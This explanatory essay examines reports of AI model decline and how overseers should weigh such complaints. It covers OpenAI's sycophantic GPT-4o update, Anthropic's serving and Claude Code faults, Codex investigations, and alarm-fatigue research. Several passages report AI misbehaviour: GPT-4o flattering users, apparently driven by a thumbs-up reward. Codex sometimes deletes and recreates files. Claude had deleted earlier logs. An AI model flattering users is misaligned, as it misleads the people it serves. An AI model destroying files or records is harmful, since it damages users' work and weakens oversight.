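A developer can send requests for one model name to a different model. Even if the weights stay the same, the answers depend on the servers, which select each word from the probabilities the model produces, and on how much reasoning the settings allow. Most products add a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions. A coding tool such as Claude Code also has a harness, the software that selects which files and parts of the conversation the model receives.

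Facchini uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model. To study both, Facchini gave models the same startup pitch many times, changing only the founder's gender, origin or university, and recorded how much money each model would invest. A year after the first test in September 2025, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths as large as before.

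A smaller bias is hardly a decline, but nothing in the model's responses revealed that it had changed.

### The testers who thought something was off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising bad ideas and agreeing with whatever they told it, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

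In an account published that May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

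The testers had correctly noticed a problem that OpenAI wasn't measuring, but OpenAI didn't act on their warning. Users' approval helped hide the problem because people often enjoy flattery, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. OpenAI thought this approval had also helped cause the problem, because a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

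OpenAI cannot tell from this episode alone how much weight to give testers' unease in general. It would also have to count the launches where testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong.

### Three faults in the servers

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had persisted and grown more frequent, and found three faults in how it served the models.

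The first problem began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers.

After one of a user's requests went to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each, and 400 of those requests (0.8%) go wrong. If the errors fell at random, about two thirds of the users would see none, and hardly anyone would see more than two or three. If each affected user instead stayed on the wrong server throughout, eight people would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. Those eight would report that the model had become much worse, and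 nearly everyone they asked would disagree.

On 25 August a faulty configuration made some servers occasionally pick very unlikely words, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer. In the same few days, Anthropic changed the code that selects each word. The change exposed an old bug in other software that sometimes excluded the most probable word. Engineers had unknowingly suppressed this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, which they removed because they thought they had fixed the cause.

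This last fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so an engineer who retried a user's failed prompt might well have seen a good answer.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and a test that records only whether the model finished a task won't show that mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic, because the change was so ordinary. People who search a log only for changes they already consider risky can miss a cause like this.

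Users' reports also helped Anthropic find how far the problem extended. After reversing the word-selection change for one model, staff noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same fault, and reversed the change there too. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change anyway. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

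Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Six months later, Claude's quality declined again for many users, but this time the causes were in the harness and its settings.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic traced the new complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

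| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Fault in clearing old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default effort level from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with far less delay. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the program, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Some evidently missed the message, including one who wrote on the forum Hacker News that he learned of the change only after the quality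 of his output had "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work.

The second change was supposed to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, by having Claude Code discard the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it discarded the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier decisions.

Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because each request had to process material that the system would otherwise have stored. VentureBeat reports that on the same day, 26 March, the company announced that customers would reach their limits sooner during busy hours. The announced change may therefore have been only part of the reason some customers ran out early.

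The third change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. After several weeks of testing showed no harm, Anthropic added an instruction to limit the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Together, the three changes looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. The first did not affect people who had set the effort to high, and the second did not affect those who never left a session idle. Many people had two problems at once in late March. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the changes was in force between 10 and 16 April, although anyone who had not installed the 10 April version could still have had the bug. According to VentureBeat, the 7 April changelog entry lists high effort as restored for business and API customers but does not mention individual subscribers, so some subscribers may have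 had the lower setting for longer.

### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the problem

Anthropic's staff often used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version could miss it.

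The bug also required a session that had been idle for an hour, so an automated test that starts a new session and runs without pausing would never trigger it, however many tasks it included. The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave its code-review tool the relevant background files, and the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

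The company examined the instruction to write less by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many tests could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

InfoQ (2026) describes the original tests as too narrow to detect the drop. They may have lacked the right kind of task, or they may have had too few tasks. Detecting a drop of 3 percentage points 90% of the time takes about 950 tasks if 10% of them flip between pass and fail, according to the formula for paired tests in the previous section.

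Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. Gradual release should help, because customers who have not yet received a change can serve as a comparison group. The list of remedies does not include tests of sessions that someone leaves and resumes, where the hardest fault occurred.

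On 16 April, the day Anthropic introduced the third change and a week before it published these findings, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a theory that users had merely got used to something that once seemed magical. The theory was reasonable, since voters on Chatbot Arena did become harder to please while the models stayed the same, but it was not evidence of whether Claude Code had changed.

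Anthropic had answered Axios' questions by pointing to a post from early March about changing the effort setting. The post was accurate but covered only one of the causes. Users complained of feeling "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not the cause.

### The logs from AMD

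The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). According to VentureBeat, she claimed that from February Claude seemed to reason much less, and that it more often stopped too early, chose the "simplest fix" or edited code without first studying it.

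Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and repeated his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that a change in February had hidden the model's reasoning from users without reducing it, so reasoning could seem to be missing from stored logs when it was only hidden. He also said that Anthropic had made two changes that did affect how much the model reasoned. It introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model vary how long it reasons, on 9 February and lowered the default effort in early March.

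Cherny's objection weakens the estimates of how much Claude was thinking. It doesn't affect the finding that Claude studied code less before editing it, because the logs record those actions whether or not they show the reasoning. The report's author also replied that the problems persisted with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking off.

The logs are still weaker evidence than a paired test. The tasks in March differed from those in January, and harder tasks could make the model stop early more often. The earlier period is also poorly documented. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a GitHub copy of the analysis, which Claude wrote, acknowledges that Claude had deleted the January logs containing most of that month's work.

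Anthropic's findings support Laurenzo's conclusion that the product had got worse, but they don't explain a decline that began in February, because all three confirmed changes came later. Adaptive thinking is a possible cause. bcherny read five sessions from another user and found that all had run at high effort, so the default effort setting hadn't caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said Anthropic was investigating, but adaptive thinking is not among the three causes Anthropic later published.

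Five sessions that an unhappy customer picked out cannot show how common the problem was. The report's author and others suspected that Anthropic was cutting back reasoning when its servers were busy, but the company denied it and no one confirmed it. Several people on Hacker News also reported a decline while using Claude through other companies' tools, which the three changes should not have affected. They may have been mistaken or noticed something that Anthropic did not find.

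### BridgeBench: a bad test during a real decline

On 12 April BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and from second place to tenth, on BridgeBench, its test of how often models make things up. It presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model.

Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. According to VentureBeat, he found that the score on the six tasks common to both runs had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer on a task that BridgeMind had run only once. The 87.6% does not match the 83.3% that BridgeMind reported for the first run, which consisted of the same six tasks, perhaps because the two calculations weighted the results differently.

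If every task counts equally, the 24 new tasks account for almost the whole fall. The original six averaged 85.4% and all 30 averaged 68.3%, so the new ones must have averaged (30 × 68.3 − 6 × 85.4) ÷ 24, or about 64%. Because the new tasks were harder, even an unchanged model would have appeared to drop by more than 15 points.

Another popular post, from 7 April, said someone had measured how much "dumber" Claude had become and found a 67% drop. Laurenzo's analysis contains the same figure, but as an estimate of how much less the model was reasoning by late February. A 67% drop in reasoning does not mean a 67% drop in correct answers.

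Claude Code really had declined for many of its users that spring, even though some of the most widely shared evidence of the decline was worthless. Refuting BridgeBench removed one reason to believe the users' complaints but didn't show that they were wrong. An overseer who answers only the weakest argument for a complaint can easily become too confident that the complaint is wrong.

### OpenAI's search for ghosts

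OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. Users had reported worse performance since about 15 September, when OpenAI launched the GPT-5-Codex model. The main product figures and staff's experience showed nothing wrong, but the company assigned a group of engineers to work on the complaints full time for a week.

The team made all OpenAI employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. It also improved the feedback command so engineers could trace a bad session to the exact hardware that ran it. They were soon examining more than 100 reports a day.

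*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI withdrew it. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of words sometimes made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, though this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated the file, which could cause damage if the process was interrupted.

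The team also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model, but decided they made no difference. It tested two months of changes to the system prompt and found no harm.

When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex compacts it by having the model summarise it, then starts again from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and more sessions were using compaction over time. Suppose Codex succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 60% of those with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate falls from 78% to 72%, even though Codex is no worse at either kind of session.

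Users could have been getting worse results even though, as OpenAI said, the model had not changed. Customers had also begun connecting Codex to more outside tools, which could have made results worse.

The search was thorough, but it could not rule out every larger fault. The team compared old and new versions of the Codex program on the current servers, so a problem with the servers could have lowered all the scores equally. Tibo does not give test scores from September for comparison.

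### Trackers outside the companies

Independent testers have tried to keep the performance records that users lack. MarginLab, for example, runs a tracker that gives Claude Code a set of programming tasks every day and checks for statistically significant declines. qwesr123 wrote in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* that Anthropic's report on the 2025 server faults prompted the project. In early 2026, qwesr123 announced in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker had found a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month.

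A drop of that size is near the limit of what such a tracker can detect. Suppose it runs 50 new tasks a day and Claude passes about half. The margin of error on one day's score is 14 percentage points, so daily ups and downs are almost meaningless. When comparing two months of 1,500 tasks each, the margin is about 3.6 points, so a fall of 4 points would be barely detectable. Reusing the same tasks every day would reduce the margin, as it does in a paired test.

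Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's pass rate with a 90% confidence interval. Even if the intervals are exactly right and neither product ever changes, each product's true rate will lie outside its interval on about nine or ten of the 95 days, so a reader looking for a bad day will find one.

A tracker of this kind should detect a lower default effort if it uses the standard settings. But a 3-point drop that lasts four days, like the one caused by the third Claude Code change, would be hard to distinguish from noise. A tracker that starts each task in a new session could run for years without triggering the bug in idle sessions. Steady scores from a good tracker are evidence against a large, general decline, but they are little evidence against a fault that depends on how people work.

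### Complaints that remain unresolved

In May 2026 OpenAI acknowledged another problem with Codex. The blogger Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, as saying on 15 May that the team was looking into reports about GPT-5.5. The next day he announced that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over the previous 48 hours or so. OpenAI did not publish a report on the issues, so outsiders cannot tell whether they explain all the complaints or only the recent ones.

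Complaints on OpenAI's forum often contain little that can be investigated. The user who began *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* described a noticeable fall in quality, particularly in following instructions, but admitted to having no solid evidence. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one person complained that GPT-5.5 ignored instructions that GPT-5.4 followed, but a difference between two models is not evidence that either has changed. Another person in the thread had seen no drop.

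The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are unresolved too. Within days of its release, praise for the model gave way to claims that it had become less intelligent. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a short item from a Chinese technology site, reported that Chinese-language users seemed worst affected, and that many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model. Users elsewhere complained more about connection failures. The site suggested that the cause might be a shortage of computing power or a deliberate restriction, but offered no evidence for either.

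OpenAI released a new version of its app on 15 September, and some users said it helped a little. These reports are weak evidence of a real fault, because people expect an improvement after installing an update, and the site quoted no statement from OpenAI about what the update was meant to fix.

快科技 also described a web page that tries to identify the model by asking it for random numbers, since each model tends to produce certain numbers more often. If the method is reliable, it could confirm that OpenAI was substituting another model, but it would not detect a decline caused by less reasoning or a shorter memory. Before relying on it, someone would have to test it on many answers from known models, including GPT-6 Astra at different settings, to measure its error rate.

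Other criticism of the Astra models concerns how OpenAI built them, not changes after release. The programmer Ronacher found that GPT-6 Astra could work on a project for a very long time and do impressive things, but wrote poor code in ways that earlier OpenAI models had not. He suspected that its training had rewarded finishing long tasks and hardly penalised bad code. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He reported that most feedback was negative.

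OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted part of this, saying that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". A customer who moves to the new model may well be worse off for some purposes, even though it is more capable. But an investigation of the servers would find no fault, because the model is behaving as OpenAI released it. The complaints about Gemini that led to Android Authority's poll also remain unexplained.

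### What the confirmed cases had in common

Neither the number of complaints nor the standing of the people who made them showed which cases would be confirmed. Nearly every case produced posts calling a model lazy or dumb. The developers' own figures were no more reliable. Initial tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI showed nothing wrong, but one company later found serious faults and the other found mostly small ones.

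Odd, specific symptoms were better evidence of a real fault than general complaints. Rising standards can make users more annoyed by a clumsy answer, but they don't explain a Thai word in an English sentence or a program forgetting what it decided ten minutes earlier. Even the small Codex bug that switched languages had a symptom of this kind. Vague complaints could also reflect a real change, as when the effort setting was lowered and users described it only as less intelligence.

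Investigations also benefited from reports that engineers could trace. Anthropic credited users who sent in feedback from the program or posted examples that others could reproduce, and OpenAI made most of its progress after it could connect a complaint to a particular server. The public complaints about GPT-6 Astra mostly lack the session records and settings that an investigator would need, so they are harder to confirm, whether or not they are true.

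The timing of complaints was useful evidence when they began or jumped at a time unrelated to a launch, as on 29 August 2025. Complaints in the days after a launch are harder to interpret because many things change at once. Servers are busiest, the first excitement wears off and people start trying the model on harder work. 快科技 observes that such complaints follow almost every major release, so their appearance after another one is weak evidence that the model got worse.

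These cases are also a biased sample, because developers have much more reason to write about a fault they fixed than about a false alarm. Suppose complaints surge 100 times, and real faults cause 30 of the surges. If developers publish reports on 20 of those faults but only 4 of the 70 false alarms, 83% of the published reports will confirm the complaints, even though users were right only 30% of the time.

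Other omissions have the opposite effect. A company may repair a fault without mentioning it, or never find it. It would also have less reason to disclose that it had deliberately cut quality than to disclose an honest mistake, and outsiders can't see the records that would show whether it had done so. The published cases show that users can detect real declines that a developer's tests miss, but they can't be used to work out how often users are right. OpenAI's Codex report comes closest to a published false alarm, but even that investigation ended with a list of repairs.

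## Deciding what to do with a report of decline

An overseer usually has to decide what to do before she knows whether a complaint is right. She can do nothing, test the product or reverse a recent change. The best choice depends on how likely a real decline is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### From a surge of complaints to a probability

Suppose a restaurant's food declines in 5% of months. A surge of complaints follows 90% of these declines, but surges also occur in 20% of other months. The owner can run a blind tasting, which detects 80% of real declines and gives a false positive 5% of the time. She also has a salt meter, which barely measures what customers are complaining about, so it detects only 20% of real declines, with the same rate of false positives. The table shows what happens over 2,000 months.

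| | Real decline | No decline | Chance of a real decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Months with a surge | 90 | 380 | 19% |
| Surge, then a positive tasting | 72 | 19 | 79% |
| Surge, then a negative tasting | 18 | 361 | 5% |
| Surge, then a positive salt test | 18 | 19 | 49% |
| Surge, then a negative salt test | 72 | 361 | 17% |

After a surge in complaints, a real decline is nearly four times as likely as before, although most surges are false alarms. If a tasting then finds no decline, the probability falls back to about 5%, where it was before anyone complained.

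A negative salt test only lowers the probability of a real decline from 19% to 17%, because the salt meter gives a negative result for 80% of real declines and 95% of false alarms. An owner who dismisses the complaints after a negative test is therefore relying almost entirely on her earlier belief that a decline was unlikely. The FDA had similarly weak grounds for rejecting the complaints about Budeprion, because the manufacturer had tested a different tablet strength from the one patients were complaining about.

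The 80% for the tasting also depends on the size of the decline. If the soup has become only slightly more watery, tasters may not notice the change, and a negative result will be weaker evidence against a decline than the table suggests.

### When to test, reverse the change or wait

Suppose an uncorrected decline costs the restaurant 100, a test costs 5, and a rollback to the old recipe costs 40 whether or not the decline is real. The rollback always fixes a real decline. If p is the probability of a real decline, the average costs are as follows.

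- Doing nothing costs 100p.
- Rolling back at once costs 40.
- Holding a tasting, and rolling back only if it is positive, costs 5 for the test, 40 × (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)) for rollbacks and 100 × 0.2p for declines the test misses. This adds up to 7 + 50p.

After a surge, when p is 19%, doing nothing costs 19.1, rolling back costs 40 and holding a tasting first costs 16.6. The owner should hold the tasting because it costs the least.

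Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived this kind of rule for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without further tests above a second, higher probability, and test in between. For the restaurant, the two thresholds are 14%, where 7 + 50p equals 100p, and 66%, where 7 + 50p equals 40.

The same calculation for the salt meter gives 7 + 86p, which is never the lowest of the three costs. At 19% it comes to 23.5, so the owner would do better to run no test than one that barely measures the problem.

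| What the owner knows | Chance of a real decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| No surge | Under 1% | Do nothing |
| Surge, no test yet | 19% | Hold a tasting |
| Positive tasting | 79% | Roll back |
| Negative tasting | 5% | Close the case |
| Negative salt test | 17% | Keep the case open and hold a tasting |

In the last row, holding a tasting costs 15.3 on average, including its price of 5, and doing nothing costs 16.6. The tasting is therefore worth holding, but would not be at a price of 7. If a suitable test is too expensive, the owner should keep the case open and wait for more evidence. If no suitable test exists, she should roll back once the probability passes 40%.

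### Which figures are guesses

The owner can estimate the cost of a tasting or a rollback fairly well, and she can count surges. But she can't know how often real declines occur, or how many of them lead to complaints, without knowing about the declines that nobody noticed. She also has to guess part of the cost of a decline, because it includes the loss of customers who leave without complaining.

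She can still check how wrong each guess would have to be to change her decision. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Figure | Value in the example | Best choice after a surge if the figure is different |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a real decline | 5% | Below 3.5%, do nothing |
| Surges in months without a decline | 20% | Above 29%, do nothing |
| Cost of an uncorrected decline | 100 | Below 83, do nothing; above about 710, roll back at once |
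| Cost of a rollback | 40 | Below 11, roll back at once; above 53, do nothing |
| Chance that a rollback cures a real decline | 100% | At 50%, do nothing |

Testing saves only 2.6 compared with doing nothing, so fairly small errors could reverse the case for it. The last row matters when the cause may lie elsewhere, for example with a supplier. A tasting would then be worth more if it also helped find the cause.

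The owner may gain more by making it cheap to undo a change than by refining her estimates. If she keeps the old ingredients in stock and can switch back for 10, she should do so as soon as complaints surge and investigate afterwards. Software companies can often reverse a change easily. Anthropic did so for one model even though its engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

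A false alarm takes effort to investigate, and it may also make staff slower to act on the next complaint. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. After a warning siren in the town of Carnation sounded falsely several times, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how people respond to alarms of varying reliability in four experiments with 256 participants. Participants did a simulated quality-control job with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group. When half or fewer were correct and participants could not check them, most people left many alarms unanswered. People left far fewer unanswered when they could check them against other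 data, even when checking took more effort, although the result depended on how busy they were.

Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. An owner who did this would investigate about one surge in five, more or less at random, and so ignore about four fifths of the real declines that caused a surge. Given the costs above, she should investigate every surge, even though most are false alarms.

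Other experiments found a smaller effect. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 UK residents played a game in which extreme weather could cost them money in any of ten seasons. Over the first nine seasons, warnings were correct about 75% of the time for one group and 42% for another. When a warning came in the tenth season, the first group was willing to pay an average of 330 points out of 500 for protection, and the second 305.

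The loss of trust was small but lasting, since early false alarms affected people's final decision about as much as recent ones. The stated probability of extreme weather had a larger effect than past false alarms. The owner could therefore tell her staff that a surge means about a one-in-five chance of a real problem, rather than telling them the soup has gone wrong. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) similarly suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, because people lose trust in warnings that seem like failed predictions.

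Evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of warnings in a county that were false alarms did not predict whether residents said they had taken protective action. Residents' estimates of that share did not match the actual figure either, so many may not have known how unreliable their warnings were. But the economists Simmons and Sutter found more deaths and injuries where recent false alarms had been more common, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

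The survey was poorly suited to detecting a cry-wolf effect because few participants had experienced reliable warnings, which left little to compare. On average, nearly 90% of warnings in participants' counties were false, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties instead of relying on what people said they did, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their analysis did not capture.

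Studies of drivers have also had mixed results. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), some simulator experiments found that false collision warnings made drivers less likely to respond, while others found similar responses regardless of the false-alarm rate.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

In adult intensive care, machines produce about 820 alarms per patient each day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond less, or more slowly, after too many alarms.

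For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses outside the room took longer to respond when the same patient had set off more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses may have been slower because they were busier.

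An accurate report of decline may not require action. In intensive care, 76% of alarms correctly reported the patient's condition, but only 13% called for action. Similarly, a customer may be right that a restaurant's soup is slightly thinner, but the difference may be too small to justify going back to the old recipe.

Slow responses to such alarms may partly reflect good judgement. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that in a later study at the same hospital, 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical, and nurses responded to these in about a minute on average. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. But Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* quotes two other researchers who called the response times "astonishing" for a leading hospital. Fifty critical alarms are too few to estimate how often nurses would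 miss one.

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of the term. Researchers mostly measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires and less often observed how staff behaved. There is therefore more evidence that staff feel worn down by alarms than that they miss emergencies as a result.

### What dismissal does to later reports

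Dismissing a correct report leaves the decline uncorrected and may discourage the person from reporting the next one. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analysed nearly 400,000 reports to FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards complaints about potholes and broken streetlights to local councils. They estimated that 18.2% of users whose first problem was marked as fixed within 35 days reported another within a year, compared with 11.6% of other users.

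They counted only fixes recorded by someone other than the original user, because people who return to update their own reports are already more active. They also allowed for whether the first report included a photo. But people who write clearer reports may still be more likely both to get a repair and to report again, so the repair may not explain the whole difference.

An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024), in *Voice in the Void*, asked 339 French students and 315 American retail workers to suggest improvements to their university or workplace. After each of four topics, the researchers told some people that they had accepted their ideas, told others that they had rejected them, and gave the rest no verdict. Among both students and workers, people whose ideas had been rejected every time felt more helpless and were less likely to accept an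 invitation to comment on a fifth topic.

Students whose ideas were rejected also offered fewer ideas as the experiment went on, but the retail workers did not, perhaps because they were paid to take part. Many of these students left early, so the analysis may understate how much rejection discouraged them. People who received no verdict were at least as willing to continue as those whose ideas were accepted. Their willingness may not last beyond a short experiment, but the result suggests that an overseer who has not finished investigating should say so instead of rejecting the complaint.

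The damage can be hard to see in the complaints that remain. Suppose years of dismissal halve the chance of a surge in complaints, from 90% to 45% after a real decline and from 20% to 10% in other months. The chance that a surge reflects a real decline is still 19%, but 55 out of 100 real declines now pass without a surge, up from 10. The owner may take the drop in complaints as a sign that the food has improved.

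Overseers can also lose the public's trust by failing to warn. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although no major eruption followed, whereas authorities' failures to warn of deadly eruptions elsewhere drew lasting criticism. These are a few extreme cases, and customers are unlikely to be as forgiving of a restaurant that keeps changing its menu for no reason.

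### Handling a case from start to finish

When a complaint arrives, the owner should record the date and the customer's own words before anyone shortens them to "soup complaint". She should ask exactly what got worse, when it was last good, how the customer ordered it and whether he had heard others complain. For software, the record should also include the version, the settings and a session that engineers can trace.

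The owner should then write down how likely she thinks a real decline is, which test would detect it, and what result would end the investigation. If she chooses the test after a quick look at the results, she may pick the one that gives the result she hoped for.

The investigator should not be anyone who made or approved the change, or whose pay or promotion depends on it. The cook who chose the cheaper stock has information the investigator needs, such as when he first used it, but he should not choose the tasters or decide when the investigation ends. In a small restaurant where everyone had a part in the change, the owner could ask a cook from another restaurant to run the tasting. The investigator also needs the old recipe and the full list of changes, including those that seem harmless.

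The owner should not reward investigators for closing cases quickly, because the easiest way to do that is to run a weak test and report that they found nothing. Before closing a case, investigators should have to state what their test could have detected.

| Result | Status of the case | What to tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A test finds the decline | Confirmed | What got worse, when it began and what the restaurant will do |
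| A suitable test finds no decline | Closed | What the owner tested and how small a decline she could have detected |
| Only an unsuitable test finds no decline | Open | That nobody has properly checked the complaint yet |
| A decline is too unlikely or too minor to justify a test | Closed without a test | That nobody tested it, and what evidence would change that decision |

The owner should also avoid telling a customer that he has merely become harder to please, unless she has tested that too.

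A closed case should reopen when new evidence raises the probability above the testing threshold. Suppose several customers who have not heard about the earlier complaints describe the same fault, and this evidence is as strong as the original surge. After a negative tasting, it would raise the probability from 5% to 18%, enough to justify another test. After a negative salt test, it would raise the probability from 17% to 47%, enough to justify a rollback if no tasting was possible. More complaints from people who have read the first ones would raise it much less.

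The owner should also reopen the case if a better test becomes available or if she finds a fault elsewhere that could explain the symptoms. Open cases need a review date, or they will in effect be closed without an explanation.

She can estimate how often she wrongly closes cases by thoroughly testing a random sample of closed ones. If 60 such checks find no real decline, it's likely that fewer than about 5% of her closed cases involved a decline large enough for the tests to detect. The checks also improve her estimate of how often complaints are right.

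### Measuring how reliable reporters are

An overseer can sometimes measure how often people report real and imaginary declines. She can introduce a planted fault, which is a real but harmless decline, to see who notices. Airport scanners use a form of planted fault when they add images of weapons to pictures of real bags. The overseer can also use a sham change, which she announces or appears to make while leaving the product alone.

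Suppose the owner waters down the soup slightly on 40 evenings and serves the usual soup on another 40. A panel of regulars complains on 30 of the watery evenings and 10 of the normal ones. The panel is therefore three times as likely to complain when the soup is worse. If real declines occur 5% of the time, a complaint raises the probability of a real decline from 5% to about 14%.

Eighty evenings are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3, which would put the probability between 8% and 22%. That range includes the owner's 14% threshold for testing, so she still wouldn't know whether the panel's complaints alone justified a test.

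If the owner says nothing on the normal evenings, she learns how often regulars complain by chance. To find out how suggestible they are, she would have to tell them that she had changed the recipe when she hadn't. The two complaint rates may differ greatly, so she should use the one that matches how real complaints arise. Whether people notice obvious planted faults would also be a poor guide to whether they notice a slow decline.

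These methods involve deception, and planted faults also give people something worse than they expected. An overseer should never plant a fault in a medicine, a brake or anything else that could hurt someone. A restaurant owner could recruit volunteers who agree that some of their meals may differ or that some announcements may be false, without knowing which. She should let them withdraw, tell them afterwards what she did and never use the results to punish someone for a false report. Lying to ordinary customers about a recipe could make them distrust her next honest announcement.

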